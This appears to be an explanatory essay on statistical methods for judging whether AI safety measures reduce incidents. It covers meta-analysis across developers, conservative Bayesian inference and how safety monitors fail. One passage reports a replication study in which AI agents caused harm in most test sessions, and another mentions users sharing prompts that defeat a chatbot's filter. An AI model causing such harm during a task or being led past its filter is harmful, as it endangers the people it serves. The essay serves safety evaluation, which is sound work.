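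Exchangeability therefore depends on what the analyst knows. Suppose they learn that engineers built the filter for English speakers, and that A and B serve English speakers while C serves customers in twelve languages. They would expect C to have the largest ratio, so the three effects are no longer exchangeable. The analyst has to include the language difference in the model or leave C out. Including it is barely workable with three developers, because the estimated effect of language would come from C alone.

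### Mean effect and heterogeneity

The usual model for exchangeable effects is the *normal-normal hierarchical model*. Friede, Röver and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases*, describe it as the most popular random-effects model in meta-analysis, the practice of combining results from several studies. It has two levels:

yᵢ ~ Normal(θᵢ, sᵢ²)

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

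At the lower level, yᵢ is the logarithm of the rate ratio observed at developer i, θᵢ is the logarithm of the true rate ratio, and sᵢ is the standard error of yᵢ, which is large when there are few incidents. At the upper level, the true effects θᵢ vary around a mean μ with standard deviation τ, the *heterogeneity*. On the logarithmic scale, no effect is 0, and halving and doubling the rate are equally far from it. For *a* incidents before the measure and *b* after, with equal exposure, y is ln(*b*/*a*) and s² is approximately 1/*a* + 1/*b*.

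The two levels combine into one statement, that yᵢ varies around μ with variance sᵢ² + τ². The best estimate of μ is then an average of the yᵢ in which each developer has the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

and the standard error of that average is 1/√(Σwᵢ).

| Developer | Log rate ratio y | Standard error s | Share of weight, τ = 0 | Share of weight, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.98 | 0.68 | 51% | 41% |
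| B | −0.92 | 0.84 | 33% | 35% |
| C | −0.69 | 1.22 | 16% | 24% |

When τ is 0, the weights depend only on the precision of each estimate, and A gets the most weight because it had the most incidents. As τ grows, the weights become more equal, because even a perfect measurement at A would describe only one developer out of a varied population. This means μ is an average over developers, not over incidents or users. A regulator who cares about total harm might give a developer with a billion users much more weight than the model does.

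For example, when τ = 0.5, the three variances sᵢ² + τ² are 0.71, 0.95 and 1.75, and the weights are 1.41, 1.05 and 0.57, which sum to 3.04. The weighted average is −0.90, a rate ratio of about 0.40, with a standard error of 0.57. With a flat prior on μ, the posterior for μ is a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Zero, which represents no effect, is 1.58 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability that the average effect is a reduction is 0.94. A sceptic could replace the flat prior with one concentrated near zero.

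A fourth developer considering the measure needs to estimate their own effect, not μ. The two will differ, so the uncertainty has to include τ a second time. The standard deviation becomes √(0.57² + 0.5²), or 0.76, and the probability of a cut at the new developer is 0.88.

| τ | Range holding 95% of developers' true ratios, if the typical ratio is 0.4 | Probability that the average effect is a cut | Probability of a cut at a new developer |
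|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 only | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 to 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.06 to 2.8 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 20 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The difference between the last two columns matters in practice. If τ were 1 and the typical ratio were known to be 0.4, 18% of developers would still have more incidents with the measure than without it. So even if it were well established that the measure works on average, a particular developer could have good reason to test it before relying on it.

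### Shrinkage

The model also revises the estimate for each developer already in the data. The new estimate lies between the developer's own result and the overall mean, and the share of the way that it moves towards the mean is

sᵢ² / (sᵢ² + τ²)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. Less precise estimates move a larger share of the way toward the pooled average. At τ = 0.5, C's estimated ratio moves 86% of the way, from 0.50 to 0.42, and A's moves 65% of the way, from 0.375 to 0.39. The probability that the measure cut incidents at C rises from 0.71 on its own data (using the normal approximation) to 0.90 at τ = 0.5, but only to 0.82 at τ = 1.

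C recorded three incidents in total, so nearly all of the rise comes from A and B. Whether that is reasonable depends on τ, and data from three developers provide very little information about it.

### What three developers reveal about τ

The similarity of the observed ratios (0.375, 0.40 and 0.50) is weak evidence that the effect is the same everywhere. When we average over μ, the three results are about 2.2 times as probable if τ is 0 as if τ is 1. An analyst who began by thinking the two values equally likely would end up only 69% sure that τ = 0.

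Closer agreement between the three estimates would hardly have helped. Even if the true effects were identical, estimates with these standard errors would agree this closely only about 2% of the time. The factor would still have rounded to 2.2 if all three observed ratios had been equal, because the standard errors are so large that a true spread of 1 would often go undetected.

Medical statisticians have studied an even more favourable case, in which two trials follow the same or nearly the same protocol. Röver and Friede (2023), in *Investigating the heterogeneity of "study twins"*, collected 26 such pairs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The 95% intervals overlapped in all 26. Two such intervals would overlap 89% of the time even if τ were twice the standard error of each trial, although people often take overlap as a sign that the effects are the same. A formal test would miss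 heterogeneity of that size 74% of the time.

One pair in the paper, the RESPIRE trials, tested an inhaled antibiotic against flare-ups of a lung disease. With 14-day treatment cycles, the ratio of flare-up rates was 0.61 in the first trial and 0.83 in the second. With 28-day cycles, it was 0.98 in the first and 0.55 in the second. The 14-day result was statistically significant only in the first trial, and the 28-day result only in the second. The trials had identical entry criteria but took place in different regions, and researchers later disagreed about whether the treatment's effect really differed. Two AI developers are unlikely to be as similar as these trials were.

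### Choosing a prior for τ

The data can't determine τ, so the probability of a cut depends on the prior for τ. A common choice is the *half-normal* distribution, the right-hand half of a normal curve centred on zero. Under this prior, small values of τ are the most plausible, and the scale, written in brackets, determines how quickly larger values become implausible. The analyst averages the probability of a cut over the values of τ, weighting each value by its prior density times the likelihood of the data given that value.

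| Prior for τ | Prior median of τ | Prior probability that τ exceeds 1 | Average effect is a cut | Cut at a new developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal(0.5) | 0.34 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Half-normal(1) | 0.67 | 32% | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Uniform(0, 4) | 2.0 | 75% | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The data barely change the prior. Under half-normal(0.5), the median of τ goes from 0.34 before the data to about 0.28 after.

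In *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) advise making this choice by translating τ into the differences it implies. At τ = 0.5, the true ratios of two randomly chosen studies typically differ by a factor of 1.6, and at τ = 1 by a factor of 2.6. For ratios on a logarithmic scale, they cite a classification in which values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5 are "reasonable", those from 0.5 to 1 "fairly high" and those above 1 "fairly extreme". They use half-normal(0.5) in most of their examples with such ratios, and suggest a prior with a heavier tail where less is known.

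One of those examples closely resembles the three-developer example. Four trials compared an iron treatment with a placebo in heart-failure patients, and the rate ratios for hospitalisation or death from cardiovascular causes were 0.44, 0.68, 1.09 and 0.87. With the half-normal(0.5) prior, the average ratio was 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 1.16. The interval for a new trial was wider, from about 0.23 to 1.75. The trials had 114 events in total, more than five times as many as the three-developer example, but the result was still compatible with no effect on average.

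Past meta-analyses can also inform the prior. Röver, Sturtz and colleagues (2022), in *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis*, fitted a model to 40 meta-analyses from a German health agency and predicted the τ of a future one. The median was 0.14, and 95% of the predicted values were below 0.46. A half-normal prior with the average scale they found, 0.22, would give a probability of 0.97 for the three developers, almost the same as if the effects were identical. But these meta-analyses covered medical treatments, and a filter's effect may vary more across AI products than a drug's does across hospitals. A comparable prior for AI would need data on a collection of safety measures, each tried at several developers.

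A set of priors can represent the disagreement about τ. In this example, the probability that the average effect is a cut falls steadily as τ rises, so an analyst only has to check the priors that put the most weight on the smallest and largest values of τ. If the set contains every half-normal prior with a scale between 0.5 and 1, this probability ranges from 0.93 to 0.95. If it contains every prior on τ between 0 and 2, the range is 0.75 to 0.97. The second set includes priors that put all their weight on one value of τ, so its range runs between the first and last probabilities in the earlier table.

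The 2020 guidance warns that a large number of alternative analyses creates unnecessary ambiguity, and it suggests expressing real uncertainty about τ in a single prior that mixes several possibilities. But readers can't tell from the one number a mixture gives whether its components led to similar results. A mixture of two priors that lead to 0.95 and 0.88 gives a figure between them, and so would many mixtures of priors whose results were much closer together. The guidance also recommends specifying the analysis in advance. This addresses the worry about ambiguity at least as well, and an analyst can specify a set of priors in advance as easily as a single one.

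### What medical statistics learned about pooling a few studies

Medicine has long dealt with this problem. *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies* (Seide, Röver and Friede, 2018) cites a review of the Cochrane Library, a large collection of medical evidence, in which half the meta-analyses had only two or three studies. Of the 40 meta-analyses that Seide and colleagues collected, 21 had two studies and 10 had three.

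The main way to test a method is to simulate data with a known true effect and count how often the method's 95% interval contains it. This proportion, the *coverage*, should be about 95%. Friede and colleagues compared several ways of handling τ by simulating meta-analyses of 3, 5 and 10 studies with τ from 0 to 1.4, 10,000 times for each combination.

The traditional method estimates τ from the data, then treats the estimate as exact and computes the interval from a normal distribution. Its coverage was adequate only when the true τ was small, roughly 0.1 or less, and was well below 95% in many other scenarios. One reason is that with few studies the estimate of τ is often exactly zero, which amounts to assuming that all the studies share one effect. The Knapp–Hartung method widens the interval to allow for uncertainty about τ. It kept coverage at or above 95%, but its intervals were extremely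 long when there were very few studies. Bayesian intervals with half-normal priors were usually shorter, and their coverage was often closer to 95%.

A second simulation by Friede and colleagues imitated two real analyses of a drug for children with liver transplants, one with three studies and one with six. The true τ was 0.75 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

| Method | Coverage, 3 studies | Mean width, 3 studies | Coverage, 6 studies | Mean width, 6 studies |
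|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated τ, normal interval | 91.7% | 2.51 | 93.1% | 1.28 |
| Estimated τ, Knapp–Hartung interval | 99.9% | 5.58 | 98.0% | 1.71 |
| Bayesian, half-normal(0.5) | 94.2% | 2.38 | 95.5% | 1.30 |
| Bayesian, half-normal(1) | 98.0% | 3.00 | 97.8% | 1.55 |
| Bayesian, uniform(0, 4) | 100.0% | 4.84 | 99.0% | 1.91 |

The first two rows use the common DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ. With three studies, this estimate was zero in 52% of the simulations, even though the true value was 0.75. The widths are on the logarithmic scale, so a Knapp–Hartung interval of average width has an upper end about 265 times its lower end. Such an interval almost always contains the true value but is too wide to be of much use. With the half-normal(0.5) prior, the upper end is about 11 times the lower end.

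Friede and colleagues recommend half-normal priors with a scale of 0.5 or 1 for rare diseases. This simulation also seems to strongly favor half-normal(0.5), but its true values of τ, 0.5 and 0.75, are fairly plausible under that prior. A Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average over its own prior, but it covers the truth too often when τ is small relative to the prior and too rarely when τ is large. If AI deployments vary much more than medical trials, intervals from half-normal(0.5) will be too narrow, and three deployments are too few to detect the mistake.

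Ignoring heterogeneity altogether is worse. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* simulates six trials with no true average effect. Intervals from a common-effect model contained the true average effect 94.5% of the time when the trials shared one effect, 72.2% when the heterogeneity was 0.4, and 45.9% when it was 0.8. Coverage from the random-effects model with vague priors stayed between 97% and 99% throughout. In the paper's example of nine cancer trials, whose figures the researchers had altered to disguise the sources, the common-effect interval excluded "no effect" and the random-effects interval included it.

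Pooling deployments as if they shared one effect can produce intervals that miss the true value more than half the time when heterogeneity is fairly high, but not extreme, by the standards of medical research. Allowing for heterogeneity loses some precision if the effects are identical, which is a much smaller problem.

### Zero counts

A successful safety measure may also leave a deployment with no incidents after the change, and the normal model can't include such a deployment. If C had recorded 2 incidents before the change and none after, the observed ratio would be 0, its logarithm would be minus infinity, and the variance, 1/2 + 1/0, would be infinite. Zero counts are common when events are rare. Of the 54 rosiglitazone trials, 15 had no events in either group and 21 had events in only one.

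The traditional remedy is a *continuity correction*, which adds a half to each count. C's counts become 2.5 and 0.5, its log ratio −1.61 and its variance 2.4. But nothing in the data justifies a half, and adding a tenth instead would give a log ratio of −3.04 and a variance of 10.5. Mathes, Schulz and Kuss (2026), in *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization*, warn that such additions can inflate standard errors and bias the results. With halves added at C and τ = 0, the probability of a cut at the three developers is 0.980. An exact calculation with the same flat prior gives 0.990, so the correction doubles the probability of no cut from 0.010 to 0.020.

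Even when no count is zero, the normal approximation is doubtful for counts as low as C's original 2 and 1. It assumes that the uncertainty about the log ratio is symmetric, but a few incidents can rule out a very high ratio much more firmly than a very low one. On the original data with τ = 0, the approximation gives 0.971 and the exact calculation gives 0.979. That difference is small compared with the effect of choosing τ, so the simpler model is still useful here.

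Exact methods replace the lower level of the model with the probability of the counts themselves. If developer i has nᵢ incidents in total and bᵢ of them fall after the change, the likelihood is

∫ Binomial(bᵢ; nᵢ, e^θ / (1 + e^θ)) × Normal(θ; μ, τ²) dθ

For each possible true effect θ, this method calculates the binomial probability of the observed split, then averages over the spread of effects between developers. Multiplying the results across developers gives the likelihood of μ and τ. Zero counts need no special treatment. With no incidents after the change and 2 before, the binomial probability is 1/(1 + ρ)², which is 0.44 if the measure halves incidents, 0.25 if it does nothing and 0.11 if it doubles them. This is weak evidence that the measure reduces incidents, as it should be with only two incidents.

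A developer with no incidents in either period contributes nothing to this likelihood, because nᵢ is zero and the binomial probability is 1 whatever the effect. *Beta-binomial* models can use such developers, because they model the chance of an incident in each period instead of only the split between periods. In a real set of 60 heart surgery trials, the standard method discarded the 35 with no strokes in either group and gave an estimate much closer to no effect than the beta-binomial models did.

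The ordinary beta-binomial model pools the control groups of all the studies, pools the treated groups, and compares the two pools, without matching each treated group to its own control group. For the developers, this would partly compare C's later period with A's earlier one, although A's incident rate could be far higher. Mathes and colleagues describe a version that keeps each pair together by conditioning on the total counts within a study. In their simulations, the two versions usually agreed but diverged when study sizes were very unequal, for example three studies with about 100 participants and one with 1,000. AI deployments can differ in size much more than that, so the version that keeps the pairs together is the safer choice.

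Better likelihoods can't make up for a lack of data. In scenarios with a median of three studies, Mathes and colleagues found that every method had very low power, so a real effect usually went undetected. Seide and colleagues found that a method based on the exact conditional likelihood did not always converge, so it sometimes gave no answer. They also describe some of the methods they tried as impractical because of frequent numerical problems.

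### What makes AI deployments comparable?

Röver and Friede count two trials as twins only if they were planned together, or one was planned as a replication of the other, and their entry criteria and treatment are essentially identical. For AI deployments, identical treatment would mean the same version of the measure with the same thresholds. Identical entry criteria would mean similar users and tasks, and systems with similar tools and permissions. The developers would also need to use the same definition of an incident, the same unit of exposure and the same underlying model, though there is some evidence that the setting can matter more than the model.

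That evidence comes from *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a system called ROGUE-AI to recreate reported failures of AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. It produced 108 offline replications of 96 incidents. Each replication places an agent in an environment with the hazard reported to have caused the incident, and nearly all have a matched control without that hazard. The researchers ran agents built on five current models. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in how often harm occurred, compared with 18% for differences between root causes and 2% for differences between models.

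If this carries over to real deployments, two developers that use the same model for different tasks may have less in common than two that use different models for the same task. But the replications deliberately cover ten kinds of setting, from coding to payments, so they probably vary more than a typical group of developers that adopt the same measure. The percentages also measure how often harm occurs, not how much a safety measure reduces it. Different rates of harm do not by themselves prevent pooling, because the baseline rate cancels.

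Wang and colleagues tested one measure directly, a warning after each tool output that stated the hazard and its consequence. Without the warning, the five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions, on replications chosen because the model had often failed them before. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the highest rate among the other models was 62%. The ratio of the rate with the warning to the rate without it was therefore about 0.03 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at least 0.63 for the model with the highest rate, a more than twentyfold difference. If τ were 1, the largest and smallest of five true ratios would typically differ about tenfold.

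A single result of 1 in 40 is imprecise, and the models did not all face the same replications, so this is only a rough guide to τ. It does suggest that a measure's effect can vary a great deal between models, even where the rate of harm varies little. Half-normal(0.5), borrowed from medicine, may therefore be too narrow for AI deployments, since it gives only a 5% chance that τ is above 1. I would include at least half-normal(1) in the set of priors.

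Exchangeability can fail in ways that don't show up in the counts. Röver and colleagues note in their guidance on priors that selective publication undermines it, and that this is hard to detect with only a few studies. Developers that share an underlying model or a supplier's filter may also share whatever makes the measure succeed or fail. The model treats their effects as independent draws, so it would overstate how much evidence they provide.

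### How many developers would be enough?

Suppose every developer had unlimited sessions and so knew its own rate ratio exactly. Each sᵢ is then zero, each weight is 1/τ², and the standard error of the average effect over k developers is

τ / √k

Sessions no longer appear in the formula, and only more developers can reduce it. To expect a posterior probability of 95% that the average effect is a cut, the true log ratio has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below zero. For a true ratio ρ, this requires

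k ≥ (1.645 × τ / |ln ρ|)²

| True average ratio | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 61 | 244 |

A measure that cuts incidents by 30% on average therefore needs about 6 developers if τ is 0.5 and 22 if τ is 1. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the effects at the sampled developers average exactly the true effect. In about half of all samples, the probability would be below 95%. An 80% chance of reaching 95% requires 13 developers if τ is 0.5 and 49 if τ is 1.

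The formula also assumes that the analyst knows τ. If they have to estimate it from the same developers without prior information, the original 6 and 22 become about 8 and 24. With only three developers, the 95% interval for τ would run from about half the observed spread to more than six times it, even with unlimited sessions.

Real developers have limited sessions, which further raises the number of developers needed. If each developer's estimate were as precise as A's, which is based on 11 incidents in total, a true ratio of 0.7 would require 16 developers at τ = 0.5 and 32 at τ = 1. More sessions per developer could reduce those numbers to 6 and 22 at best.

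All of this concerns the average effect. Even unlimited evidence from other developers would leave uncertainty about the effect at a new one, because effects vary between developers by τ. If the average ratio were known to be exactly 0.7, the probability that the measure reduces the incident rate at the next developer would be 0.76 with τ = 0.5 and 0.64 with τ = 1. According to a result that Röver and colleagues present in the 2020 guidance, evidence on rate ratios from infinitely many other developers is at most as informative as (2/τ)² incidents at the new developer, which is 16 incidents if τ is 0.5 and 4 if τ is 1.

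## What can be concluded when few or no incidents follow the measure?

Suppose developer C had recorded no incidents after adding the measure. How strongly this suggests that the measure works depends on how many incidents C would have had without it. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution and C would have averaged one over the period, there is a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of seeing none even when the measure does nothing. If C would have averaged three, the chance is 5% (e⁻³).

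The same arithmetic limits how strongly a clean record can support the measure. A clean record fits best with the measure preventing every incident, because zero is then certain. If C would otherwise have averaged m incidents, zero is eᵐ times as probable if the measure prevents every incident as it is if the measure does nothing. This factor is 2.7 for m = 1 and 20 for m = 3. A sceptic who began with odds of 1 to 10 that the measure prevents every incident would end at roughly 1 to 4 if m is 1 and 2 to 1 if m is 3.

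C doesn't know its own average either. If it counted three incidents before the change, the true average could easily have been one or two. If the measure does nothing and exposure is equal in both periods, the probability that three incidents in total all fall in the earlier period is 1/8. That is two and a half times the 5% chance of seeing no incidents after the change if the average were known to be three.

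A developer can support the claim that the incident rate is now low using only data from after the measure was introduced. Showing that the measure lowered the rate also requires a baseline, because a system that never had the problem would have a low rate too. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have mostly worked on the claim of a low rate, and their main tool is a robust Bayesian method that can handle zero counts and very limited prior beliefs.

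### Conservative Bayesian inference

The method dates from 2011, and engineers first applied it to systems such as nuclear reactor protection. Let X be the unknown probability that a single use of the system causes an incident. The assessor doesn't write down a full prior for X, and states only one belief, that X is at most some small value ε with probability θ:

P(X ≤ ε) = θ

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses the assessor's stated belief without extending it to a complete prior curve, because that would add assumptions the assessor can't justify. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior that agrees with the stated belief and reports the lowest posterior confidence that any of them gives.

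Suppose the system then completes n uses without an incident, and the assessor wants to claim that X is at most p, where p > ε. If X = x, the probability of this clean record is (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as x rises. Under the worst prior, the record is as improbable as possible if the claim is true and as probable as possible if it is false.

The belief θ has to sit somewhere between 0 and ε. A clean record is least probable at ε, so the worst prior puts all of θ there. The remaining 1 − θ can go anywhere above ε. Any of it between ε and p would support the claim, so the worst prior puts all of it just above p, where the claim is barely false and a clean record is still fairly probable. Bayes' rule then gives the lower posterior probability of the claim:

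θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With ε = 0.0001, p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, the clean record has a probability of 0.741 at ε and 0.050 at p, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by about 15. An assessor with θ = 0.5 ends up with a confidence of 0.94, and one with θ = 0.1 with 0.62. The upper posterior probability is 1 in both cases because the rest of the belief could lie between ε and p, so the method reports only the lower one.

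Being cautious about the shape of the prior greatly lowers the confidence here. A uniform prior on X gives a confidence of 0.95 after the same 3,000 uses, although it starts with only a 1 in 10,000 chance that X is below 0.0001. The worst prior with θ = 1 in 10,000 gives a confidence of 0.0015. The uniform prior gives a high confidence because it places nearly all its probability on failure probabilities far above 0.001, which a run without failures quickly rules out.

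### The belief must be stricter than the claim

If a developer knows from long experience that the system caused an incident in 1 in 1,000 uses without the measure, and nothing else has changed, then "X is below 0.001" and "the measure lowered the rate" are the same claim. If the measure had no effect, the 3,000 uses would have led to three incidents on average, and luck alone would give a clean record 5% of the time. The lowest confidence that the measure lowered the rate depends on what the assessor believed about the size of the effect.

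| Prior belief, held with probability θ | ε | Confidence, θ = 0.1 | Confidence, θ = 0.5 | Confidence, θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The measure removes at least 90% of incidents | 0.0001 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| It removes at least 50% | 0.0005 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| It removes at least 10% | 0.0009 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| It does not increase incidents | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

In the last row, where p = ε, the confidence stays at θ however many incident-free uses the developer logs. The worst prior puts probability θ at 0.001 and the rest immediately above it, and a clean record is almost equally probable at the two values. For a claim stricter than the belief, the confidence is zero, because all of θ could lie between the claimed bound and the believed one.

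An assessor can learn from a clean record by this method only if they already give some probability to an effect larger than the one they want to prove. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the measure helps, but has no view about how much, can't use the method. This limitation seems fair to me, because three thousand clean uses can't distinguish a rate of 0.00099 from one of 0.00101, and someone who considers only such tiny effects plausible shouldn't be persuaded.

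### Self-driving cars

The most developed applications concern autonomous vehicles. A much-cited study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Its benchmark was the American rate for 2013, 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The study used no prior. It calculated that cars with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. That distance is about three divided by the rate.

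*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) repeats the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference, for a company whose engineering goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If they start out only 10% confident, it takes 476 million. At 50% confidence, the formula gives about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure. At the time, the self-driving company Waymo had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads.

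Prior confidence can save about 200 million miles, but somebody has to justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify them by conventional means. Many safety measures for AI systems are themselves trained models, so this argument is much harder to make for them. Strong confidence has also been badly wrong in conventional engineering. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, mention the first version of the Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

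When accidents are rare, more common events are easier to count but may be a poor measure of safety. Companies that test self-driving cars report disengagements, in which a human driver takes over, and these have become less frequent. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating them as a measure of safety. Some drivers take over needlessly, and some miss real dangers. As the car improves, drivers may also trust it more and pay less attention, which would reduce disengagements without making anyone safer. An AI developer that counts sessions flagged by human reviewers could have the same problem.

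A more modest option, taken by Bishop and colleagues, is to ask how likely a system is to get through a limited period of future use without a mishap. If the assessor is 90% confident that the system has no dangerous faults, then after any period of clean operation, the probability of getting through another period five times as long is at least 0.94. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to show up later.

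The period is measured by the amount of use, so it passes faster in a growing fleet. If a manufacturer adds cars at a constant rate, a first year without incidents supports this confidence for only about another year and a half. This claim suits a cautious rollout, but it doesn't show whether a measure caused the good record.

Zhao and colleagues show with several examples that a prior that is the worst case for one claim may be far too optimistic for another. For the earlier 3,000 clean uses with θ = 0.5, the prior that maximises the expected incident rate puts half of its probability at about 0.0005. Someone who reused this prior for the claim that X is at most 0.001 would report a confidence of 1, because all of its probability lies below 0.001. The correct lower bound on the confidence is 0.94.

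### When incidents do occur

A single incident changes which prior is the worst. Suppose one of the 3,000 uses had caused an incident. An incident would be nearly impossible if X were extremely small, so the worst prior now moves θ from ε towards zero. This prior describes an assessor who thought the system was either almost perfect or unacceptable, and who has just learned that it isn't almost perfect. If the set of priors allows X to be zero, the lower confidence falls to zero, and further use without incidents cannot raise it.

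The 2019 and 2020 studies avoid this by also assuming that X can't be below some limit. If the limit is one in a million, the confidence with θ = 0.5 drops from 0.94 to 0.02 after the incident, and the system needs about 9,600 uses in total, with no second incident, for the confidence to recover. If the limit is one in a billion, it needs about 16,500. Under the uniform prior, the same incident lowers the confidence only from 0.95 to 0.80. An assessor may choose between these limits with little thought, but after an incident this choice can matter more than the choice of θ.

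Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for data that contain failures. The assessor divides the possible values of X into intervals, states a probability for each, and evaluates the claim that the next m uses will all succeed. In their example, the stated probabilities match a uniform prior on three intervals, with boundaries at 0.000001 and 0.0001, and the target is a 99% chance that the next 46 uses all succeed.

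| Failures observed | Uses needed, uniform prior | Uses needed, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

Leaving the shape of the prior within each interval unspecified multiplies the required testing by about ten with no failures and by between five and six with one or more. After a failure, at least three intervals are needed, because with two the worst-case probability of future success is always zero. Even with three, if the upper boundary were above roughly 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, no amount of further testing after a single failure could establish a 99% chance of 46 successes.

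The three developers had 6 incidents after the change and 15 before, so they face the same difficulty. Applying the method directly to their rate ratio, ρ, removes the need for a known baseline. Suppose an assessor gives a probability of 1/2 to the measure leaving between a quarter and a half of incidents, and leaves the other half of their belief unspecified. The worst prior puts one half at ρ = 0.25 and the other at ρ = 1, and the lower probability of a cut is 0.83. If the assessor widens the range to between a tenth and a half, the lower probability falls to 0.22. This is because the wider range lets the prior put all of the assessor's belief in the measure on a 90% cut, which fits the data worse than no effect does.

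The wider range gives a much worse answer, even though it looks more open-minded. As with the quantile classes, the remedy is to divide the range of plausible effects into several intervals before counting.

### Operating conditions

All the calculations so far assume that every use carries the same risk. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that ignoring differences in operating conditions can make even a conservative analysis too optimistic. In an invented example, five cars drive a total of 500 miles under five kinds of conditions without an accident. Popov's model estimates both the accident rate and the amount of driving in each.

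Before the test, the expected share of driving in the most dangerous conditions is 10%. The cars then drive 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in those conditions, which raises the expected share to about 23%. The lack of accidents lowers the estimated accident rate in those conditions from 0.0066 to 0.0047 per mile, but not by enough to offset their larger share. The expected accident rate over all driving therefore rises from about 0.0023 to 0.0025 per mile.

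In the detailed model, the probability that the overall rate is at most 0.001 therefore falls from 0.028 to 0.023. An ordinary Bayesian analysis that treats all miles alike raises it to 0.054. Conservative Bayesian inference, which is supposed to give the worst case, leaves it at 0.028, a more optimistic result than the detailed model's.

The difference at this target is small, and the conservative figure stayed the same only because the belief and the claim used the same bound. Popov's model also treats the test miles as evidence about where people will drive in future. If the testers had sought out dangerous roads, the larger share would reflect their test plan, not customers' habits, and the clean record would be good news. The opposite mistake is more worrying. A developer could log thousands of clean uses in short customer-service chats and then claim a low incident rate for a product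 that people also use for long coding tasks.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, reply that the method guarantees the worst case only for a given statistical model and given evidence. Its result would have been conservative in Popov's example too if the analysis had included the operating conditions. This is correct, but the practical problem mostly remains, because an assessor can include only the conditions that somebody thought to record. A companion paper, *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025), describes a failed attempt to find real data for the detailed model. None of the accident databases examined from the United States, Britain and Germany seemed to have enough detail.

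Popov also criticises the method for being too pessimistic once accidents occur. With two accidents in the 500 miles, the confidence it gives that the rate is at most 0.001 falls to about one in a million, while the detailed model still gives 0.022. The cause is again the lower limit on X, 0.00001 in this example, because a system that good would almost never have two accidents in 500 miles.

### Coarse failure records

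The reply to Popov comes from a paper mainly about missing detail in failure records. A monitor that decides whether to block an action can fail by letting a harmful action through or by blocking a harmless one. Some logs record only that the monitor failed. Salako and Muhammad compare what an assessor can conclude from such a log and from one that also records the type of failure, using a safety monitor in a self-driving car as their example.

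With no failures, a log that records the type of each failure supports exactly the same confidence as one that doesn't. After one failure, the two can differ without limit. Suppose the assessor's beliefs set a minimum for the monitor's total failure rate but not for each type separately. A finite number of further clean uses restores 95% confidence if the log omits the type, but no number does if the log records it. The beliefs allow for a good monitor whose only failures are blocking harmless actions. If the one failure was a harmful action that got through, that rules out this kind of monitor, and the worst prior allows for no other kind of good monitor.

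If the assessor also states a minimum rate for each type, confidence can recover, but slowly. In one of the paper's scenarios, recovery takes about 10 trillion further clean uses, roughly a thousand times as many as with the coarse log.

Using the coarse log with a worst-case method isn't cautious enough when the assessor doesn't know the failure types. For any single prior, the confidence from the coarse log is a weighted average of the confidences from the detailed logs consistent with it, so at least one detailed log gives the same confidence or less. Salako and Muhammad therefore recommend calculating the lower bound for every possible combination of failure types and reporting the smallest.

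Much of the size of these gaps comes from extreme priors, since few engineers believe that a monitor could be incapable of one type of error. The direction of the effect is the same under less extreme priors. A developer can easily record the type of every incident and state a plausible minimum rate for each type before counting. Incidents that never reach the log are a separate problem.

### When one use affects the next

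The formula (1 − x)ⁿ treats each use as an independent trial, but failures often come in clusters. A car that enters a storm may make several mistakes in a row, and once one user of a chatbot finds a prompt that defeats its filter, others can copy it. A long run without incidents is then weaker evidence of safety, because the conditions that trigger failures may not have arisen yet.

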